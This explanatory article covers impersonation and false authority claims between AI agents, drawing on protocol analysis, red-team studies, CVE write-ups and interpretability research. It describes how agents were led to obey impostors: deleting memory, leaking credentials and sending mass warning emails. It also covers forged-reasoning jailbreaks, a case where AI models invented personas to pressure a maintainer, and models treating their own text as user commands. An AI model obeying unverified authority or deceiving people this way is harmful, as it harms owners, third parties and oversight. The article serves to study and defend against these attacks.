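# Impersonation and false authority claims in messages between AI agents

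## Agents, messages and claims of identity

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running shell commands, sending email or calling a payment service. Agents now take many of their instructions from other agents, mostly in ordinary written language. These messages usually include some indication of who sent them, which may be false. A message may carry the name of an administrator who didn't write it, or relay an order that no customer gave. An agent that accepts such a message can pay out money, delete files or disclose data.

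### The parts of an agent system

Agents work over many turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes them as calling tools, changing the state of the systems they work on and adapting to the results. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the harness as what calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The harness also assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, tool results and sometimes notes from earlier sessions.

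The harness inserts role tags, which label each part of the context as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. Some developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's instructions override a tool's. A role tag records where the harness put a piece of text, not necessarily who wrote it, so messages from a person and from another program can both be tagged "user".

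For larger tasks, an orchestrator agent often divides the work among subagents and combines their results. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes one such system, in which a lead agent analyses the question, devises a strategy and launches several subagents that search in parallel. One company runs all of those agents. When agents act for different principals (the people or organisations whose instructions they should follow), they need a common way to address each other.

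Agent2Agent, or A2A, is an open standard that lets one agent find another and send it tasks. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, Google released the standard in April 2025 and version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026. The foundation took in the project that August. Each agent states its name, address and skills in a machine-readable Agent Card, but the caller cannot see its tools, memory or model.

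The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as an open standard under which developers expose data through MCP servers and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. The protocol's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In many systems, an agent receives a task over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol and calls MCP servers to carry it out.

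### A refund request, from the network to the context

Suppose a shop's orchestrator handles customer complaints, and a payments firm runs a separate agent that can move money. A customer complains about a broken kettle, and the orchestrator decides to ask the payments agent for an $80 refund.

Before the orchestrator can request the refund, it needs a credential, typically an access token, which is a string of characters that a server accepts as proof of who is calling. The shop obtains the token in advance, outside A2A. The orchestrator's harness then sends a web request with the token in a header, a line of technical information that precedes the content. The body holds the message, which consists of an identifier, a role and the text requesting the refund. The sample request in the second part of Ghumare's guide has the same structure, but it is for driving directions instead of a refund.

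The payments firm's server reads the header first. The 2025 A2A specification requires a server to authenticate every incoming request, and the official enterprise guidance treats remote agents as standard web applications so that A2A can rely on the security tools companies already have. The server rejects a request with a bad token and returns an error code. This check happens in the transport layer, the software that carries and authenticates messages before any model reads them. If a request passes, there is good evidence that the shop's orchestrator sent it.

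The server then hands the message to the agent, and the proof of the sender's identity can be lost at this step. In Ghumare's sample server, one line of code extracts the text of the message and passes only that text to the agent, leaving out the header and the verified identity. This is a teaching example, and a production system may well pass the identity along. But *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) points out that the gap originates in the protocol's design. A2A puts the sender's identity in the header and not in the message body, so nothing cryptographic ties a statement in the text about its sender to the party that actually sent it.

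The harness then builds the context by wrapping the incoming text in a role tag and placing it alongside the system prompt, the descriptions of the agent's skills and any retrieved memories. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes an entry channel by five properties: the channel itself, the origin the agent assigns to the content, the trust label carried into the context, the weight the content receives there, and the credentials and triggering paths the channel accepts. A server can enforce which credentials the channel accepts before the model runs, but the assigned origin and trust label reach the model only as more text, if at all.

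The role tag can make the problem worse. In Ghumare's client code, the calling agent's message has the role "user" because A2A gives that role to the caller. If the payments firm's harness copies that value into its own role tag, the orchestrator's order gets the same tag as a human user's message.

Finally, the model reads the context and proposes a tool call, which the harness runs. Suppose the orchestrator's text included a statement that the shop's finance director had approved the refund. Because the server verified the orchestrator's token but nobody verified the director, the model has only that statement as evidence of the approval.

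Proof of identity can also be missing before this point or lost after it. The JavaScript sample server in the same guide starts with authentication switched off, so it never has proof of who is calling. And if the payments agent passes the job to a bank's agent, the bank's server authenticates the payments agent and may receive no information about the shop. A2ABreak, a security analysis of A2A cited by Han, lists this loss of identity along a chain as a weakness that an attacker can exploit without breaking any of the protocol's rules. A harness can partly make up for the missing proof by writing the verified name, or a warning, into the context. Of the two harnesses in Han's tests that supported A2A natively, hermes-agent labelled incoming A2A messages and openclaw did not. Such a label is natural-language text, so it works only if the model takes it into account.

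### Three questions about one refund

Authentication answers the question of who sent a message. In the refund case a valid token answers it: the shop's orchestrator did.

Authorization means deciding what a given sender may request, such as whether the orchestrator may ask for this refund. The shop might let its orchestrator refund up to $50 alone and require a manager's approval above that. The $80 request would then deserve a refusal even though it came from a genuine sender. The message may also be false. The kettle may never have broken, and neither the token nor the spending limit shows whether it did.

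*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal model around a similar case, a $100 expense claim that the company has not in fact approved. The model uses three maps of the system. The first shows which agents can deliver messages to which. The second lists the combinations of credential holders whose joint endorsement authorizes a given action. The third shows who can request the action from the tool, and whether the tool checks for that endorsement before it acts. An agent can appear on one map but not another. For example, a relay may deliver a signed approval it has no right to sign, and an agent with access to the payment tool may have no right to approve a payment.

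Their model also shows the limits of checking. A tool that verifies the digital signatures on an approval can establish that the right parties endorsed this claim, for this action, recently enough. But if one of those parties has lost control of its key or made a mistake, a false claim can still have a valid proof. Even a recently signed claim can be false if the facts have changed since. For the refund, the payments agent would need a source independent of the message, such as the shop's order database or the carrier's record of a returned parcel.

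The protocols cover a caller's identity much more fully than the scope of its authority. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) argues that A2A and MCP specify in detail how one agent asks another for something, but not what happens when an agent needs authority it lacks. This slightly overstates the gap in A2A, since version 1.0 lets an agent pause a task until it gets a credential or a human approval. According to Ghumare, the pause grants nothing by itself, and an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. AGNTCY is right that a gap remains, because the shop and the payments firm still have to decide for themselves how much money an approval covers, and for how long.

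### Kinds of false claim, and what each requires

Forging a sender name requires the least of an attacker, who writes text that claims to come from an administrator, the user or the orchestrator. The attacker needs only a way to get that text into the agent's context, such as an account with the same service or a document that the agent will open. In Han's experiments, the attacking agent held a valid credential for the target's A2A address and claimed, in one line above its request, that the message came directly from the local user. Authentication worked, but it did not stop the authenticated client from using another party's name. Han set no privilege levels on the channel, so a stricter server might have rejected the request. In the July 2026 version of MCP, each request also carries the client's identity ("my-app" in Model Context Protocol's example), which the client's own software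 fills in.

A genuine sender can also relay a forged order. For example, a customer's email might contain a passage made to look like an instruction from the shop's management, which the orchestrator then turns into a refund request. The orchestrator and its token are genuine, but the order came from an outsider. The attacker has to get text into something the orchestrator reads, and the false order has to remain intact when the orchestrator restates it. Stronger authentication between the orchestrator and the payments agent doesn't help, because the payments agent would correctly conclude that the orchestrator sent the message.

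To alter a message in transit, an attacker needs a position between sender and receiver, such as a point on the network where the connection lacks encryption or authentication, or control of a gateway or intermediate agent that handles the messages. Encryption protects each connection separately, so an intermediary that decrypts a message can change the amount or the account number before forwarding it. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) lists interception among the main threats to agent messages, along with replay, in which an attacker captures a valid message and sends it again. The shop's refund could then go out twice, even though nothing in the second request had been altered.

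An impostor can use a false description of an agent to receive orders rather than give them. An attacker publishes an Agent Card that lists skills the agent does not have, or runs a cheaper model under the name of a better one. This requires a web address and a listing where orchestrators look for agents. Ghumare describes a variant in which the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address that receives tasks. The shop's orchestrator would then send its customers' payment details to the attacker. A signature on the card can expose the change, but it does not show whether the organisation that signed the card can be trusted with the work.

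The last possibility is a stolen or fabricated credential. The attacker must obtain a working token, perhaps from a log file or a compromised machine, or find a server that accepts a token it should reject. This usually takes more effort than writing a false name, but it does more damage because the transport layer then identifies the impostor as verified. Long chains of agents increase the exposure. Ghumare warns that every agent along a chain can read a credential sent inside the messages, so credentials should go by a separate channel. The July 2026 release of MCP closed two related gaps by requiring clients to check which authorization server issued a response before they exchange a login code for a token, and by forbidding them to reuse one server's client credentials at another.

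### Prompt injection and impersonation

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the indirect form, the text arrives through an outside source, such as a web page or document. Han credits Greshake and colleagues with identifying the weakness behind this form, which is that the outside content shares a context with the user's instructions, with no structural boundary between them.

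Impersonation overlaps with prompt injection. A line on a web page formatted as a notice from the agent's administrator is an injection that uses a false identity. But an injected command need not name a sender, and much impersonation involves no injection. A thief with a shop's token can send a plainly worded refund order through the proper channel, and a payments agent will process it as designed. Likewise, an Agent Card that exaggerates an agent's skills contains no command.

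Surveys of the field tend to treat prompt injection and impersonation separately. Louck and colleagues list prompt injection separately from compromised or impersonated agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) sorts 193 threats into nine categories, including separate ones for injection, identity and provenance, and trust exploitation. A language model generated the candidate threats and a certified practitioner reviewed them, so the list shows what could go wrong but not how often it does. Most research has focused on the injection side. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with attacks on a model's inputs, which include prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to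 ignore its safety rules) and subtly distorted inputs. It describes message injection and impersonation as a new channel of attack that opens up once agents work together.

An agent that summarises web pages can defend itself by treating any instruction it finds in them as suspect, because its legitimate instructions don't come from web pages. The payments agent can't apply that rule to its incoming messages, because it receives genuine requests through them. A forged refund request may match a genuine one word for word, in which case the agent needs evidence from outside the text to tell them apart.

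## Impersonation found in live agent systems

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in early 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and command shells. It reports eleven main cases and five more in which the attack failed. In several of these sixteen cases, the attacker pretended to be someone else.

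### A changed display name

Each agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source harness that left incoming A2A messages unlabelled in Han's tests. The researcher who set up an agent was its owner and kept administrative control, and everyone else counted as a non-owner. The agents talked with people and with each other mainly on Discord, a chat service where each account has a permanent user ID and a display name that the account holder can change at any time. On every turn, OpenClaw added text files to the model's context, including the agent's operating instructions and a profile of its owner. These files identified the owner but gave the model no way to verify that a message came from that person.

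In the eighth case, the target was Ash, an agent that ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. A non-owner kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The non-owner then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

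Next, the attacker opened a private channel with Ash under the same false name. This time Ash accepted the attacker as its owner, based on the display name and the tone of the conversation. Style alone can influence a model's judgement of who is speaking. Ash followed orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people. The attacker also changed the agent's name and added instructions that reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash also obeyed an order to shut down the system, but the exchange they reproduce shows only preparations for a shutdown.

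The earlier defence didn't carry over because each channel had its own history. In the shared channel, the context included the attacker's older messages, so the model could compare the user ID before and after the name changed. The private channel had no older messages and no record of Ash's earlier suspicions. Ash's instructions apparently didn't say which user ID belonged to Chris, so the ID alone couldn't show that the attacker was someone else. In the shared channel, Ash had caught a change of name, which is easier than recognising a stranger who uses the owner's name from the start.

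Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's system instructions, so that the agent can compare a sender's ID with it in every new session. They call this a partial fix. It works on Discord because Discord's IDs don't change, but other services through which an agent takes orders may not have an equivalent.

Several researchers tried and failed to pass as an owner before one of them discovered the private-channel route. The team set out to show that such weaknesses exist, not to measure how often they appear, and it did not document every failed attempt, so the case gives no attack success rate.

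After the two weeks, one of the researchers used the same method to harm a third party. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that a named person was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list and tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The post failed only because Moltbook had temporarily suspended the account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, other participants wrote to ask about the email.

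Non-owners often didn't need to impersonate anyone. After another non-owner complained about a privacy breach and said that time was short, Ash gave him a file listing 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The agents did most of what non-owners asked as long as it looked harmless. Impersonating the owner, Chris, mattered for orders that Ash would otherwise take only from him.

Another non-owner gained authority over Ash through a document. He persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory, but he could still edit the text. He later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of these, Ash sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. Checking the sender would not have helped Flux, because the email did come from Ash. Ash also shared the link to the constitution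 with a third agent, Jarvis, without being prompted.

### Impostors that the agents turned away

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher named Andy. A colleague emailed both agents from his own address, claiming to be the real Andy. He said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and asked the agents to stop listening to the "fake Andy". Both agents identified the message as social engineering and refused.

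The two agents were right, but their check was circular. They asked for confirmation on Discord and accepted as proof a reply from Andy's account saying he was still their creator. A thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents then congratulated each other on Discord, but their agreement added no evidence because both had relied on the same account.

The colleague also offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof. Doug objected that this would let the person making the claim decide what counted as evidence. Shapira and colleagues consider this reasoning sound, but point out that the same reasoning would lead an agent to reject a real owner who had lost access to the accounts. The agents had no trusted contact outside the two platforms whose security was in doubt.

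These cases don't show that Claude resists impostors and Kimi does not, because the attacks were different. Nobody ran the private-channel attack on Doug or Mira in the published cases.

In another test, a researcher tried to pass off instructions as coming from the system. He asked an agent to publish a fake system broadcast with hidden instructions for other agents, showed it commands inside an image, and typed text that imitated configuration changes and administrator tags. The agent remarked that "fake authority tags don't grant authority" and refused every time, across more than 14 variations of the tags.

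This result may not show resistance to false authority, because every request in the test was for something harmful, such as spreading disinformation or explaining how to steal a car, and the agent could refuse without deciding who was asking. But an owner is entitled to order an agent to delete files or shut down, so the decision to obey such an order depends on who sent it. The agents could also recognize impersonation. When a researcher asked one of them to send an email with a forged sender address, it refused and correctly described the technique as the basis of phishing.

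### The same mistake in OpenClaw's own code

OpenClaw's developers had made a similar error in ordinary software. The harness lets an operator set an allowlist of accounts that may talk to an agent. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the allowlist for Discord checked display names instead of permanent user IDs. Anyone with a Discord account could adopt a listed name and get the access meant for its owner. Version 2026.5.7 fixed the flaw.

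OpenClaw had the same kind of problem on three other chat services:

- On Telegram, it matched usernames, which a new person can take over once the previous holder gives them up, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-28480* (2026) explains.
- On Slack, it could match display names. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* adds that the practical effect depends on how the operator has configured the agent.
- On Matrix, a network of independently run servers, it matched display names and also the first part of an address without the server, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026). Two people with the same username on different servers could therefore pass for each other.

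Ash's model misjudged a name in its context, whereas the allowlists let the wrong person through before any model read the message. The model could have noticed the impersonation only if the harness also showed it the sender's permanent ID and told it which ID to expect. The allowlist flaws are much easier to fix than Ash's error, since a program that compares two ID numbers will do it the same way in every channel.

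A fixed identifier gives little protection if the agent has to remember to check it. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes a test of an OpenClaw system in which two agents handled a company inbox and passed tasks to each other. The testers wrote from an outside Gmail address as "Dan", the team lead, and asked for access to a test environment during a supposed emergency. The system searched the mailbox and sent back cloud keys, database passwords and server logins.

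The sender's address was suspicious, and one of the two configurations explicitly told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests, but the agent failed under both. In its reasoning afterwards, it acknowledged that it had broken the rule. Yet the same agent investigated a malicious login request, visited the address behind it and stopped before granting access. Varonis ran the tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and found both models vulnerable to this kind of social deception.

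Extra warnings about unverified senders and urgent requests helped in the less serious scenarios, but did not fully protect the credentials. Varonis recommends requiring human approval for actions such as forwarding credentials, and limiting access to data when an outside email starts the task. The company sells security products, used mock data and published no success rates, so the test shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

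### ServiceNow: an email address as proof of identity

Ash and the email agents had at least some evidence that the sender was an impostor. A flaw at ServiceNow caused the platform itself to confirm the impostor's false identity.

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from outside programs such as Slack. A newer application, Now Assist AI Agents, let outside programs and agents reach ServiceNow's AI agents by the same route. AppOmni, a security company, found that an outsider could give these agents orders by posing as any user whose email address they knew. The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2025-12420.

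The route had two checks. The first used a secret, similar to a password, to authenticate the program that sent the message. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer's system where the new channels were active. The second check linked the person behind the message to a ServiceNow account. It accepted an email address alone as proof of identity, without requiring a password or a code from a phone. The platform then treated the outsider's messages as coming from the account's real owner.

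On their own, these faults had limited consequences. An attacker could send the IT support staff a request in a colleague's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. The agents made the problem much worse. ServiceNow's endpoint for the agent-to-agent protocol required an account, and AppOmni could not get around that requirement. But this endpoint only reformatted requests and placed them in Virtual Agent's queue, so a message sent through the chatbot's endpoint could start the same agents without a login. It could even start agents that the customer had never deployed to any channel, as long as they were active and the impersonated user had the necessary permissions.

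For the demonstration, AppOmni impersonated an administrator and called an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to all customers. The agent could create records in any table of the database. AppOmni told it to create a new user and give that user the administrator role.

The agent didn't act immediately, because ServiceNow had set its tool to ask for confirmation before each change. The attacker couldn't see the question but guessed when it would come and sent an approval a few seconds later. The agent created the user, asked again before assigning the role and received the same blind approval. The attacker then reset the new account's password and logged in as an administrator. The request for confirmation added no security because the agent accepted the answer from the same false identity that had given the order. Doug and Mira made much the same mistake when they tried to verify Andy's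 Discord account by messaging that same account.

The model probably could not have recognised the impostor. According to AppOmni's reconstruction, which is partly guesswork because some of the code is hidden, the platform put the calling user's name and message into the agent's short-term memory before the agent started. The false identity therefore came from the software the model had most reason to trust. The request for a new administrator account with an outside email address might have looked suspicious, but administrators sometimes create such accounts. The platform should have verified the user's identity when linking the account, before the model read anything.

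AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. AppOmni warns that customers may have built other agents that are just as powerful, or account links that are just as weak, and recommends requiring a second factor whenever the system links an outside identity to an account. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date. It has a commercial interest in that judgement because it sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, but ServiceNow also treated the flaw as critical, rating it 9.3 out of 10 in the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026).

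The demonstration is the only known use of the flaw. The flaw became public in January 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. In an advisory quoted by Red Hot Cyber, ServiceNow also said it knew of no attacks on its customers.

### Moltbook: every agent's key in an open database

Moltbook, where Ash tried to post its warning, is a Reddit-style site on which agents post, comment and vote. Each agent has a secret key, and the site accepts a post as the agent's own if it arrives with that key. This check works only while the keys remain secret.

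The security company Wiz investigated Moltbook and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that a database key was visible in the code that the site's web pages sent to every visitor. Supabase, the database service that Moltbook used, allows such public keys as long as the site owner sets rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set those rules, so the key gave full access to the database.

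Anyone could therefore read the keys of all 1.5 million registered agents and use them to post or send private messages as any agent. Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly independently found the same fault, which 404 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

A visitor could also change existing posts without using an agent's key. Wiz confirmed this by replacing the text of a live post with a test message. An attacker could have put new instructions under a popular agent's name, in a post that other agents had already read and discussed.

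An agent reading such a post could not have discovered who wrote it, because the author's name and the account's history and reputation score would all have been genuine. The content might have looked suspicious, especially if it contained a command, but the agent could not have detected that the key was stolen or that somebody had edited the text, so the protection had to come from the database.

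Even correct database rules would not have stopped people from registering and posting as agents themselves, because Moltbook did not check whether an "agent" was an AI. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each.

Wiz first contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January 2026, and the site closed the last gap about three hours later. The first repair stopped outsiders from reading the agents' keys, but they could still edit posts until another fix an hour and a quarter later. The published timeline covers repairs to the database and does not mention new keys for the agents. Any key copied before the repair would have kept working until Moltbook replaced it.

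Wiz reports no malicious use of the flaw. The only confirmed tampering it describes is its own edit to a post, but it writes that the exposure raises questions about the integrity of all posts, votes and scores from that period.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of the known impostors in these cases was a real attacker. The ServiceNow and Moltbook flaws affected real products, but only security researchers are known to have used them. Ash and the email agents ran in test environments.

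In one real incident, AI agents used false identities to deceive humans. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that this had happened during security tests of frontier models. *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reported that models from two major companies had adopted the identities on their own initiative. In the most serious case, according to the institute's account in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026), an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online personas to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

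The lack of a known attack in the ServiceNow and Moltbook cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the ServiceNow flaw or of OpenClaw's Telegram flaw, but it made those assessments within two and four days of publication. Such attacks are also hard to find afterwards. ServiceNow processed the impostor's orders under the real user's identity, so an investigator who looked only at the account name would see an administrator creating a new user. On Moltbook, a post made with a stolen key would carry the same name as the agent's own posts. To tell them apart, the operator would need other records, such as the network address behind each request, and a reason to look at them.

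## Why models believe text that sounds like a trusted speaker

Ash obeyed a stranger because of a display name and a familiar tone. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model identifies the speaker mainly by how a text sounds, even when that conflicts with the role tag around it. This could explain mistakes like Ash's.

### How a role probe works

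A model reads its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the role tags are also tokens in that sequence. At each layer of the network, the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the token from weighted sums of those numbers. If it predicts well on new text, the hidden states contain information about that property.

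A role probe trained on ordinary conversations would be hard to interpret. Text tagged as a user's message tends to look like a question or request, and text tagged as the model's reasoning reads like analysis, so the probe could learn to recognise the style instead of the tags. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. Because the copies had the same words, the probe could distinguish them only by the tag's effect on the hidden states.

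For each token, the probe outputs a probability for each of five roles, and these add up to 100%. The token's "Userness" is the probability of the user role, and its "CoTness" is the probability of the reasoning role, named after "chain of thought", the usual term for a model's written reasoning. The team accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

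### Style against tags

The first test used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages and the model's answers averaged 3% and 5%. With every tag removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the team wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if a user had pasted it in, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

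The probe was trained only on the effect of tags, yet it responded just as strongly to reasoning-like text that had none. Style must therefore change the hidden states in much the same way as a real tag does, and it has the larger effect when the two conflict. Anyone can imitate a style, but attackers normally can't insert a genuine role tag, because the model's provider or the harness controls those.

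The pattern held for user messages in four open-weight models and 200 real conversations. User messages wrapped in tool tags kept 76–88% Userness, and the probability of the tool role never rose above 20%. A command hidden in a web page creates the same mismatch when an agent opens the page. The probe detects only certain patterns in the hidden states, so other patterns could still carry a record of the true tag.

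For the system role, position mattered more than the tag. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens in scored only about 5%. A harness that places an owner's rules late in the context may therefore weaken them, although Ye and colleagues checked the effect in only one model.

### Forged reasoning and declared speakers

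To test whether a misread role changes behaviour, the team added to each harmful request a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was acceptable. A model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without re-examining them, so it does the same with a forged conclusion that it mistakes for its own. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark without the forgery, and with about 60% when it was added. The rate with the forgery ranged from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to more than 80% for three of the other models.

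The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones worked 63% of the time. But when another model reworded the forgeries in a neutral style without changing their content, success fell from 61% to 10%, and average CoTness in gpt-oss-20b fell from 79% to 29%. In that model, replacing just the phrase "The user", which is common in its reasoning, cut success to 42%.

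Rewording changes many things at once, so another experiment left the attacker's command unchanged and varied the text around it. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. Ye and colleagues put this command into 212 frames. Some stated in plain words that the following text was from the user. Others imitated the formatting of other chat systems, attributed the text to a tool, or named no speaker. The team measured the Userness of the command only, not the frame.

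Simply declaring that the user was the speaker moved the command towards the internal pattern that a real user tag produces. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent leaked the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Among frames that declared the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness still went with roughly 1.8 times the odds of a leak. Han's attacker relied on the same kind of declaration when it claimed to be the local user.

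The closed models in these tests date from 2025. In a June 2026 write-up of the work, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but apparently by learning to distrust text that doesn't sound like their own thinking. That defence still depends on style, so a better imitation could defeat it. They also report that, even without an attacker, Claude models sometimes produce text that sounds like a user's command and in later turns treat it as a real instruction from the user, which could let an agent approve its own request.

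### Whether the role signal causes the obedience

Userness and CoTness could predict a successful attack without causing it. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them), repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction. Mogford then changed the CoTness of forged reasoning by adjusting the model's hidden states without changing the text, but attack success barely changed. With CoTness set to about 93% in both cases, forgeries in the original style succeeded 75% of the time and reworded ones 25%, which suggests that something other than CoTness was responsible.

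But the method failed a control, because pushing the hidden states in a direction designed to change compliance also had almost no effect. The adjustments may therefore have been too weak to reveal a cause. A stronger method replaced the hidden states of the forged passage with those of its reworded version, which cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. Random changes of the same size lowered it just as much, so this test couldn't isolate the effect of the role signal.

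Two other observations made Mogford lean towards the view that the role signal only accompanies the real cause. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions the probe reads, and CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style. These tests covered one model and 16 harmful requests, and Mogford considers the question unresolved.

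One of the paper's authors replied to Mogford that the probe measures role confusion but doesn't give access to the internal feature that controls it. The author conceded that the rewording experiment is harder to interpret and considers the fixed-command experiment cleaner evidence. Only the frame around the command changed in that experiment, so whatever raised both Userness and success must be the perceived role or a part of it. This argument is fairly strong for declared speakers, but a frame that names a user also makes the text look more like an instruction and less like data, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

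Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five internal signals on two newer open-weight models, with 2,000 injection attempts for each. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A role probe adapted to measure resemblance to system text scored 0.82 and 0.80 on the attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 on those that failed. A detector trained to recognise injections did best on the attacks that failed.

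This supports a link between role confusion and obedience in models that Ye and colleagues did not test. However, the best predictor of a successful attack was how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's original instruction (scores of 0.95 and 0.89). A misread role may be one reason for that shift, but the comparison doesn't show that it is the main one.

### Deference to a "verified source"

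A model can also trust a source too much without mistaking it for anyone else. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions with one right and one wrong option. They recorded each model's correct answers, then added a note attributing the wrong answer to a "verified source". Seven of the models switched to the wrong answer on between 45% and 88% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, first answered that Ophelia is a moon of Uranus, but chose Saturn after the note was added. The eighth model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, changed only 0.6% of its correct answers, although the researchers could score only about 77% of its responses.

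The wording of the note made a large difference. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when the note was hedged, 21% when it was more assertive, and about 67% when it cited a verified source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a similar tendency in everyday requests for reading suggestions. The seven models it tested in five languages objected less often to a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend.

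In half of Kumar and Chopra's models, the user had much less influence than the source. Grok-4.20's error rate rose by less than one percentage point when a user claiming to be an expert gave the wrong answer, but by 80 points when the verified source gave it. GPT-5.4's error rate fell slightly after the user's claim and rose by about 35 points after the source's. The two effects were closer in size in Qwen3.5 and the OLMo models. Developers increasingly train models not to agree with users automatically, but these results suggest that this training can leave deference to sources largely intact.

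The researchers then looked for the two kinds of deference inside the open-weight models. They averaged the hidden states for prompts in which a source endorsed the wrong answer and subtracted the average for prompts with no endorsement, which gave them a "source direction". They computed a "user direction" in the same way from prompts with a user's endorsement. If *h* is a hidden state and *v* is one of these directions, scaled to length one, then replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* removes the component of *h* along *v*. If agreement with the source then drops, that direction plays a part in the agreement.

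In three models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11. When the user made the claim, removing the user direction reduced agreement by 16 to 42 points. The separation isn't complete, since in OLMo-3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. The two directions also point almost the same way. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part represents who did.

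A further test altered only that distinction, by shifting the hidden states of the endorsement from "source" towards "user" while leaving the prompt unchanged. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between agreement with sources and agreement with users. These three models evidently represent, at least roughly, who made a claim, and that information affects whether they accept it.

### Mistaken identity, deference or nothing to check

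An agent may obey an impostor for any of three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. It may have mistaken the impostor for someone else. It may have recognised that the speaker was unverified but deferred to the claimed authority anyway. Or it may have had no way to check and helped whoever appeared to be asking, as its training encourages.

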